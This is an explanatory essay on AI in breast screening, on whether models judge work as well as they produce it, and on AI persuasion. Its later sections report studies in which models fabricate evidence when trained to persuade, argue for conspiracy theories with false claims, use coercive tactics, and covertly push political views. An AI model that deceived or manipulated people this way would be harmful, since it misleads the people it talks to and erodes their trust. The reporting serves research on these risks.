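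Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures correspond to a modest rise in d′, from about 2.8 to 3.0, which a lower threshold can't explain.

The recall rate hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Based on the detection rates in that analysis, about 28% of recalled women had cancer in the AI group and about 25% in the other group.

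The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the result met that standard. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 12% reduction at these rates.

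*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that earlier results from the trial showed a 44% lower reading workload. Most of that reduction follows from the reading rule. If a tenth of examinations score 10, 100 women require 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%.

### Better software or a better job for it?

Transpara is a convolutional neural network that learns its own features from labelled mammograms, so it can use visual patterns that no programmer thought to define. Such networks have clearly outperformed systems that use hand-designed features in image recognition since 2012.

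The software's job had also changed. CAD gave a radiologist more spots to check, while Transpara was used to decide which examinations needed a second radiologist. The Swedish trial changed both the software and its job, so it can't show how much each contributed. An earlier British trial suggests that the job mattered. Old-style CAD had disappointed as an addition to one radiologist, but *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) tested it as a replacement for a second. In the trial, which randomly assigned 31,057 women, one radiologist with CAD performed similarly to two radiologists.

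Tests of newer programs working alone also suggest that better software isn't the only reason for the improvement. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers set an AI system's threshold to match the specificity of the radiologists who read each mammogram first. At that threshold, the system detected 68.3% of cancers and the radiologists detected 68.6%.

Some modern programs would still add false alarms if nobody checked their results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first reader on 115,973 British mammograms. The system caught 54.1% of cancers and the reader caught 43.7%, counting those that surfaced over 39 months. But the system's specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%, so on its own it would have raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 women without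 cancer. It still discriminated slightly better overall, with a d′ of about 1.7 compared with 1.5.

Further improvement may be slow. A newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the version in the Swedish trial. For interval cancers, which radiologists most need help with, the share stayed at about 45%. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* also notes that several competing systems have reached almost the same overall accuracy, which may be the limit for software working alone.

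### Cancers that would never do harm

Even a program that recognised every cancer and raised no false alarms would not distinguish cancers that would eventually cause symptoms from those that grow too slowly to do so in a woman's lifetime. Finding one of the slow cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary treatment, including surgery. Because the biopsy does find cancer, the case counts as a correct detection rather than a false alarm, which raises both sensitivity and positive predictive value.

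Old-style CAD probably made overdiagnosis worse. Some evidence suggests that in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue, don't all become dangerous. In both American studies, radiologists found more in situ cancers with CAD but no more invasive ones. A likely reason is that CAD was best at marking calcifications, which are often the visible sign of in situ cancer. On screening mammograms that had led to a diagnosis, MammoReader marked 92% of calcification clusters but only 79% of other lesions.

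The Swedish trial showed the opposite pattern, with AI improving sensitivity for invasive cancer but not for in situ cancer. The European panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), though the researchers report that difference only descriptively.

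This is reassuring but doesn't settle the matter, because a small invasive cancer can also grow slowly. The published rates imply roughly these numbers:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer surfaced during the follow-up period. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally likely to have cancer, so apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later or not at all. Catching cancers before they surface is the purpose of screening, but finding ones that would never have surfaced is overdiagnosis.

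The trial's results can't yet distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. If AI had found only the 11 cancers that would otherwise have become interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 77%, so roughly half of the reported improvement depends on cancers whose importance is unknown. Longer follow-up could help. If both groups now have the same kind of screening and the standard group's total catches up, the extra cancers were mostly early detections. An excess that persists for many years would point to overdiagnosis.

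A developer would find it hard to train a program to distinguish harmful cancers from those that would never have caused harm. A biopsy can confirm that a patient has cancer, but doctors treat most of the cancers they find, so almost nobody can label the ones that would have been harmless if left untreated.

### Counting the years

The Swedish trial started 23 years after the approval of ImageChecker and 13 years after 2008, when CAD was already in wide use. Its results on interval cancers came 18 years after 2008. Most of the extra five years went to enrolling the women and waiting for missed cancers to appear. These figures are upper limits on how long the software took to improve, because a good enough program may have existed before anyone ran such a trial.

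Gradually refining the old method didn't stop it from adding false alarms. In January 1999, the FDA approved an ImageChecker update that, according to beudamed, "significantly reduces extraneous marks". Recalls still went up at the facilities in Fenton's study, which used ImageChecker.

For years, the evidence against CAD had little effect on its use. Fenton's results appeared in 2007 and Lehman's in 2015, but *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that more than 92% of American facilities with digital mammography had a CAD system by 2016. Medicare didn't stop paying for it until 2018. By then CAD was costing more than $400 million a year and was also causing unnecessary tests and worry for the women who had them.

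The approval studies had tested whether radiologists could find more cancers with CAD, and the payments rewarded them for using it. Neither depended on whether patients benefited. Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, whose 2022 article UCLA Health summarises, want Medicare to tie payment for newer AI to patient outcomes and not just to "improved technical performance in artificial settings".

England is running a large trial before deciding how widely to use the new software. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), and had begun recruiting by early December. Hospitals may have to adjust the software as well as test it. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 British sites without letting it affect anyone's care, they had to reset its threshold because the new mammograms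 differed so much from the earlier ones.

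## Can AI models judge what they can produce?

A biopsy can show whether a radiologist read a mammogram correctly. No such test exists for an essay or a research proposal, so somebody has to judge it. If AI models could judge such work reliably, they could check their own and one another's. The proof about merging labels doesn't address whether they can.

There are two opposite expectations. In mathematics and computing, people usually think that checking an answer is easier than finding it. It takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. (Whether finding really is harder than checking for a very broad class of problems is the P versus NP question, which is still open.)

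The other expectation comes from *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2023), which argues that models can produce expert-looking work without understanding it, because they learn directly to reproduce it. A person who can write a good summary can nearly always recognise one, but a model that can write one may not be able to. If this is right, producing text is the crude capability, and telling good text from text that merely looks good is the discriminating one.

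### The generative AI paradox

West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 collections of language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. In one version of each task, the model wrote an answer and paid workers decided whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model chose the right answer from a list. The workers also chose answers from the lists and rated answers written by people, which gave a human score for both versions. On 10 of the 13 collections, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them, and on seven of those both models did.

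GPT-4's success at choosing depended heavily on the wrong answers in the list. It picked the right news summary 100% of the time when the wrong ones belonged to other articles, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. Random guessing among five or fewer candidates would do at least as well, so something apparently drew GPT-4 to the wrong summaries, possibly their style. People had written the right summaries, while GPT-4 had written the subtly wrong ones from articles in which the researchers had swapped a name or two. The paid workers also often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones.

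The researchers also asked models questions about text the models had written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house. When asked about the story, it answered that one of the friends, an architect, had sketched the house once.

For images, Midjourney generated pictures from written descriptions, and a separate program, OpenCLIP, which matches images to text, chose which of two pictures fit a description. In easy comparisons, the wrong picture came from a different description, while in hard ones it was a failed attempt at the same description.

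| Source of descriptions | Midjourney drew a match | OpenCLIP chose correctly, easy | OpenCLIP chose correctly, hard | People chose correctly, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (real photographs) | 85% | 100% | 63% | 86% |
| PaintSkill (objects, counts, positions) | 80% | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| T2ICompBench (unusual combinations) | 71% | 100% | 69% | 94% |
| DrawBench (difficult requests) | 63% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

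Midjourney's scores overstate how often a single picture matches its description. Midjourney draws four pictures for each description, and the researchers counted a success if any of the four matched, because users pick the best one. If the four attempts succeed or fail independently, a single picture matched only 22% to 38% of the time. The true figure is likely higher, because failures probably cluster in the difficult descriptions, but the published rate still depends on a person picking out the good picture.

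The paradox also compares models with people. West and colleagues define it as holding when a person who produces work as good as the model's would be much better than the model at judging such work. A model could therefore be better at judging than at producing and still show the paradox. For part of the human comparison, the researchers assumed that an average person draws worse than Midjourney and can answer simple questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

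One of their tests had the opposite result. They asked GPT-4 for text that met exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. The model was often better at checking whether it had met the constraints than at meeting them.

These models are more than three years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The contrast between easy and hard negatives is more useful, because it shows that judging also has a crude version and a discriminating one.

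### Recognising a fact before recalling it

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it judges them, so it compares the model with itself. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three classes of gap, and in each of them judging is typically ahead:

- **Factual:** a model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it names the capital.
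- **Computational:** checking a solution takes less work than finding one.
- **Aesthetic:** a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it. Models have likewise preferred the work of stronger models to their own without being able to match it.

To study the factual class, the researchers invented 150 facts that no model could have seen before, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models on ten sentences about each fact and tested them after every pass through the sentences. The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. More training usually closed this gap, although one small model, Phi-4 Mini, still had it at the end of training.

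A model can therefore neither state nor recognise a fact that appears very rarely in its training data. If the fact appears more often, the model can recognise it but not state it, and if it appears often enough, the model can do both.

Davidson and colleagues found the same three regimes in commercial models, using share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both state and recognise many of the recent, widely reported facts, but never fully managed both for lottery numbers, which hardly anyone writes about. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, averaging 84%. The usual correction for guessing lowers that average to 68%, which cuts the lead of judging scores over stating them from 34 points to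 18.

This kind of recognition can be shallow. When the researchers retrained a model on a new answer to an old question, it gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. They also asked commercial models whether a song had held a particular place in the Billboard chart in a particular week. The models were worse at rejecting a hard negative, a song that had held that place a week earlier or later, than a random wrong song from the top ten.

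On the generative AI paradox, Davidson and colleagues say only that West and colleagues tested a different class of task, and that the two results needn't have the same cause. They don't explain why the gaps run in opposite directions. Part of the reason is probably that one study compares models with people and the other compares each model with itself. The scoring also differs. A fluent story can satisfy a reader who doesn't check the details, but a wrong basketball score is wrong however well the model phrases it.

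### Two kinds of safety research

Only some tasks in AI safety research have a clear measure of success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes AI agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Because the failures were measurable, nobody had to know in advance which method was best. The results depend on how accurate the measures are, though, since a method could lower a deception score without making a model more honest.

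Models did much worse at judging research that nobody had yet carried out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

To build the test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals entered the test only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart.

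So these pairs are far apart on the researchers' scale. GPT-5-mini got 96% of the widest pairs right in the triage study, and a model that shared the researchers' scale but with more noise should also do well on wide pairs here. The low scores suggest that the models were partly using a different scale. Each proposal answered a question, and the models focused on how well it did so despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Reversing the order of two proposals also shifted some models' stated preferences by up to 25 points.

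Even Fable 5's 60% may be partly luck. The other 18 models all scored within the range expected from guessing, and if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would be more than one in three. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, which could be a sign of real ability.

Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. This kind of judgment therefore doesn't seem to have improved along with general ability. A larger test would be more conclusive. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals labelled with conference reviewers' soundness scores, though those labels are opinions too.

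The human standard is also less reliable than one would expect from the 77%. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgments, and it rose further when Baig and colleagues kept only large differences in score. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The researchers and Fable 5 might both have judged differently with more time.

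### Are the proposals any good?

Poor judgment shows that production is ahead only if the models also write good proposals, and the evidence on that is mixed. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* describes an earlier Stanford study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals that were competitive with those of human experts but was less convincing as an evaluator. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents read a recent paper and proposed five inexpensive follow-up experiments. The researchers compared the agents' expectations for each proposal with its outcome, and concluded that the agents were worse at judging their proposals than at making them.

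In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also ran a small blind test, entering two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for a research programme without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. But the team had chosen those two from 40 candidates, so human judgment had already helped.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) is less favourable to the models. It compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from the research literature as of 2025, with papers published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals below the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because published ideas have usually survived some testing. Still, the pattern suggests that the ability to produce ideas also has a crude version, which yields proposals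 that read well but have plans that are unlikely to work.

### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof is the opposite case. A mathematician or an AI model writes a proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, so precisely that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program then checks each step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how elegant it is or whether anyone finds it convincing.

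*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, was announced in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns where a particular function equals zero, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859, but a computer can check a finished Lean proof without any mathematical insight. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof themselves.

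A reliable checker also makes an unreliable model useful, because the model can keep trying until a proof passes. This stops working when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the checker will accept an average of 0.9 correct proofs and about 100 wrong ones, so less than 1% of the accepted proofs will be correct, and more attempts won't improve that share.

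This is the gun detector's problem again, with the model's success rate as the base rate. For half of the accepted proofs to be correct, the judge could accept only about 0.09% of wrong proofs. If the model were right half the time, 90% of the proofs accepted by the original judge would be correct. Judges therefore have to be most reliable on the problems that models solve least often.

### When production outruns judgment

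These results suggest that models are better at producing work than at judging it when there is no easy, reliable way to check it. GPT-4 could check the third word of a sentence by counting, and it was often better at checking such constraints than at meeting them. It did badly at finding a swapped name in a summary, which required comparing the summary with a long article. Lean can check proofs, and the ten failures in small models could be measured, but there is no quick test of whether a safety proposal is worth pursuing.

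The lack of a check is not enough to make a model better at producing something than at judging it. When recalling facts, GPT-5.4 had only its own memory to check a 2013 basketball score against, yet it was better at judging scores than at producing them. Aesthetic judgments are also an exception, since no simple test exists for good prose and models can still prefer writing that they can't match.

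The difference may lie in what the judge needs to know. Stating a fact and recognising it depend on the same memory, and recognition can work even when that memory is weak. But a model judging a research proposal has to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run, while a model writing one only has to produce text that resembles good proposals, and its training data probably contain many of those.

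A narrower condition fits the cases better. Models are less able to judge work than to produce it when the work can look right but be wrong, and neither a check nor the model's memory reveals the difference. This is an inference from a handful of studies, and researchers need to test it on tasks they choose in advance.

Models may also seem better at producing work than at judging it partly because people score the two differently. When there is no check on a model's work, reviewers read it for a few minutes and may pass it because it is polished, whereas a model that judges has to match a particular answer. Baig and colleagues partly attribute the respectable ranking of one of their AI-written proposals to reviewers' limited time.

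AI agents are making some research proposals easier to check by making the experiments that test them cheaper to run. A laboratory that can afford to run all five experiments an agent proposes doesn't need a model to pick the best one. This won't help with research on risks from AI systems that don't exist yet, because there is nothing to run the experiments on.

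## Do AI models become persuasive before they become accurate?

A busy reviewer may approve a polished research proposal without checking it, and people who discuss politics with a chatbot can hardly check its claims during the conversation. The crude version of persuasion is changing someone's mind, while the discriminating version is persuading people of what is true, choosing arguments that suit the person, and knowing when not to persuade. A model that persuades people equally well of true and false conclusions has only the crude version, however persuasive it is.

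In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models. Each model was told to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the average conversation raised agreement by about 9 points. The table shows the effects of various changes to the models, in percentage points.

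| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.6 | higher in larger open models tuned the same way |
| Information about the person | +0.4 | – |
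| Open models trained to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |

The reward model predicted how much each of a dozen or more possible replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with GPT-4o from August 2024, so strong persuasion doesn't require a large company's resources.

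The three changes that most increased persuasion all reduced accuracy. But when the researchers tuned models in the same way, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, so there is no sign that models simply become persuasive at a smaller size than they become accurate. The pattern is less consistent among commercial models, whose makers tune them differently. GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older.

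### Persuasion by volume

Hackenburg and colleagues think models persuade mainly by making many claims that can be fact-checked. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the conditions they tested. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

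A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the number of claims per conversation rose from an average of 5.6 to 22.1, and the inaccurate share rose from 16% to 30%. Those conversations therefore contained about three times as many accurate claims (15.5 instead of 4.7), but about seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 instead of 0.9).

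### Debaters and canvassers

The crude capability, persuasion, is now very strong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

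The AI also beat professional canvassers at raising real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for years. A text conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The AI's lead over the debaters depended on speed and length. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's pace and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It then only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

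It isn't clear why making more claims persuades people better. Each claim may add a little, or making more of them may raise the chance that one suits the person. In the second case, a persuader can make many claims instead of choosing the right one. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of changing a particular person's mind. At least one of 12 claims will work 46% of the time, and at least one of 37 will work 85% of the time, even if the persuader knows nothing about the person.

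Most of the effect on opinions had worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people another chance to give after about four and a half months.

The size of the effect also varies with the subject. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots often moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in experiments across four countries.

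### Fitting the argument to the person

In the 2025 study, giving a model information about the person added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The methods ranged from including the person's own explanation of their view in the model's instructions to training a reward model on their age, gender and politics.

Some smaller studies have found larger effects from personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes a 900-person experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with personal information about someone had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without it. That comparison mixes the benefit of the information with any advantage GPT-4 already had over people. Four studies by Matz and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between personalised and general messages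 from ChatGPT, and the personalised ones had more influence.

In the 2025 study, even a model without a profile of the person could respond to what they said. The small effect therefore shows that a profile adds little beyond this, not that tailoring is useless. So far, most of the AI's persuasive power seems to come from having plenty to say, whoever it is talking to.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

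Participants in all these experiments were paid to sit through a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some people's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

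If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have moved the result by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation would have moved it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot mostly lacked opportunities to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. This rarity only partly explains its weak effect. After a standard adjustment for people who never saw the argument, the effect on a broader measure of opinion was still only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open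 conversation.

Timing probably exaggerates the difference. Participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, but many of the covert mentions were weeks old by the time they were asked. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

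Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could instruct the chatbot to persuade more forcefully, but users and auditors would then detect the persuasion more easily. The experiment gives little support to the fear that a chatbot can quietly change opinions through ordinary conversation, at least with instructions this restrained.

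### Does the truth have an advantage?

If true conclusions were easier to argue for than false ones, persuasive models would favour accuracy without anyone designing them to. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. In one experiment the model was allowed to lie, and in another it was told to use only accurate arguments. The study measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

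| Instructions | Side argued | Change in belief | Clearly false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| May lie | For the theory | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| May lie | Against it | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Accurate claims only | For the theory | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Accurate claims only | Against it | −11.0 | 4.0% |

When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive arguing for and against conspiracy theories, and participants rated its arguments for them as stronger. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the effect, leaving people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

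The instruction to be accurate cut the harmful effect by nearly two thirds and barely changed the beneficial one. GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14 points in those. Belief must have risen by about 8 points in the others to produce the overall average. So a little over half of the reduction in harm came from weaker arguments, and the rest came from GPT-4o not promoting the theory.

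That remaining 8-point rise shows why accurate claims aren't enough. Fact-checking each claim won't catch a persuader who misleads with true facts, either by leaving out context or by placing two facts side by side to suggest a connection.

Accurate arguments do weaken belief in conspiracy theories among people who already hold them. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI dialogues reduced such beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested possible causes of this effect by removing them one at a time in experiments with 2,193 people. The effect remained when the AI said its goal was to change the person's mind, and when a single tailored message replaced the dialogue. It weakened substantially only when the researchers removed the facts and arguments.

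Halving the length of the AI's replies in that study made little difference to how persuasive they were, which is some evidence against the idea that volume alone persuades. The participants had explained why they believed the theory, so the AI could answer those reasons directly and may have needed fewer claims.

People also have to trust the source. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a truthful model corrected false beliefs 28% less when people had first read that it was biased against their party.

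### By-product or limit?

A model trying to persuade people might make false claims because it doesn't know enough true ones, or because it hasn't been told to be accurate. GPT-4o's results favour the second explanation. A single instruction cut its clearly false claims in support of the conspiracies from 22.8% to 5.9%, so it could evidently tell many false claims from true ones.

False claims also don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all their conditions, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was also almost unrelated to whether people felt it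 had lied.

Training a model to persuade can make it fabricate much more. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, with another AI model as the juror. The training aimed only to raise the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify anything the prosecutor made up. Against a sceptical juror, training increased the number of claims the models invented from about one per trial to more than six.

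In this setting, fabrication was associated with larger changes in belief, unlike in the experiments with people. One likely reason is that a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence can add new claims only by inventing them. AI jurors may also be easier to fool than people.

The prosecutors got worse at recognising their own fabrications during training, which suggests that the models' limited ability partly explains their behaviour. But after the researchers taught them to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, the prosecutors still used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics. The models failed to act on a judgment they could make, which differs from the generation-verification gap.

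Training for both goals worked better. Wei and colleagues explained which tactics were acceptable, showed the models honest examples from a stronger model, and subtracted points for each unacceptable tactic. The smaller model used unacceptable tactics 72% less and the larger one about 60% less, while the models' effect on the juror's belief still grew by 31% and 49%. Rewarding belief change alone had increased that effect more, by about 76% and 132%. The penalties also reduced coercion more than they reduced false or distorted claims.

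Developers seem to lose accuracy mostly when they optimise for persuasion alone. Belief change is easier to measure than accuracy because a participant only has to move a slider, while someone has to check every claim to see whether it is accurate.

### Knowing when not to persuade

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also tested four newer models, all allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the conspiracy theory when instructed to, and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. Between 41% and 89% of their claims for the theories were false. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction only 21% of the time. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. All four were among the most advanced models at the time, so the difference probably comes more from how their developers chose to train them than from general ability.

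GPT-5.2 mostly switched to arguing against the theories instead of declining to persuade. That was nearly always right in this study, because fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the participants' theories false and only about 2% true. But a model that argued against anything resembling a conspiracy theory would have done almost as well. Testing whether a model can tell when a theory deserves rebuttal would require more theories that sound far-fetched but are true, such as the Watergate cover-up.

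## When is a crude capability good enough to deploy?

A system that confuses similar cases can still be worth using if it prevents much more harm than its mistakes cause. Whether it is good enough to deploy therefore depends on what people do with its output as well as how well it tells those cases apart.

### A rule for acting on an alarm

Let p be the chance that an alarm is true. If acting on a true alarm prevents harm b, and acting on a false one causes harm c, the average benefit of acting is

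pb − (1 − p)c

which is positive when

p > c / (b + c)

The right-hand side is the threshold an alarm has to meet. For the school detector whose alarms are true 0.9% of the time, we set b to 10,000 in any common unit of harm. The table shows three responses to 1,000 alarms, 9 of them true. The harm figures are invented, and the table assumes that each response would prevent the same harm if the alarm were true.

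| Response to every alarm | Harm if false (c) | Bar | Net benefit over 1,000 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person glances at the picture | 1 | 0.01% | +89,009 |
| The school locks its doors | 20 | 0.2% | +70,180 |
| Armed officers go to the school | 500 | 4.8% | −405,500 |

The detector is good enough to justify having someone look at a picture, but not nearly good enough for sending armed officers. Whether a system is fit for use depends on the action it triggers. A check between the alarm and the action can also change the answer. In the earlier cascade example, 18% of the alarms were true after one reviewer had checked them, which is well above the threshold for sending officers.

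The rule leaves open how well the response works and what b should be. A glance helps prevent harm only if a confirmed alarm leads to a response that works. How well it works hardly matters for the glance, since the bar would still be only 0.1% if the response prevented a tenth of the harm. It matters more for sending officers, as does the value of b. Anyone who put b above about 55,000 would send officers to every alarm.

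The rule also adds up harms to different people as if they were interchangeable. A whole school benefits from a gun detector, while a false alarm harms the student who was flagged.

Finally, 0.9% is an average. Alarms with high scores are more likely to be true than alarms that barely pass the threshold, so an organisation that knows how likely an alarm is to be true at each score should compare that likelihood, rather than the average, with the bar.

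### Epic's sepsis predictor

Epic released its sepsis predictor in 2018 as part of its medical-record software, and hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it by the time outside researchers tested it at the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 with sepsis. The predictor raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about 12%, involved sepsis.

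Of those 843 patients, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged. If alerts can help only such patients, checking every alert is worthwhile when finding one of them prevents more than about 37 times the harm that a check causes. A quick look at a chart could easily meet that threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Giving antibiotics to every flagged patient would be much harder to justify.

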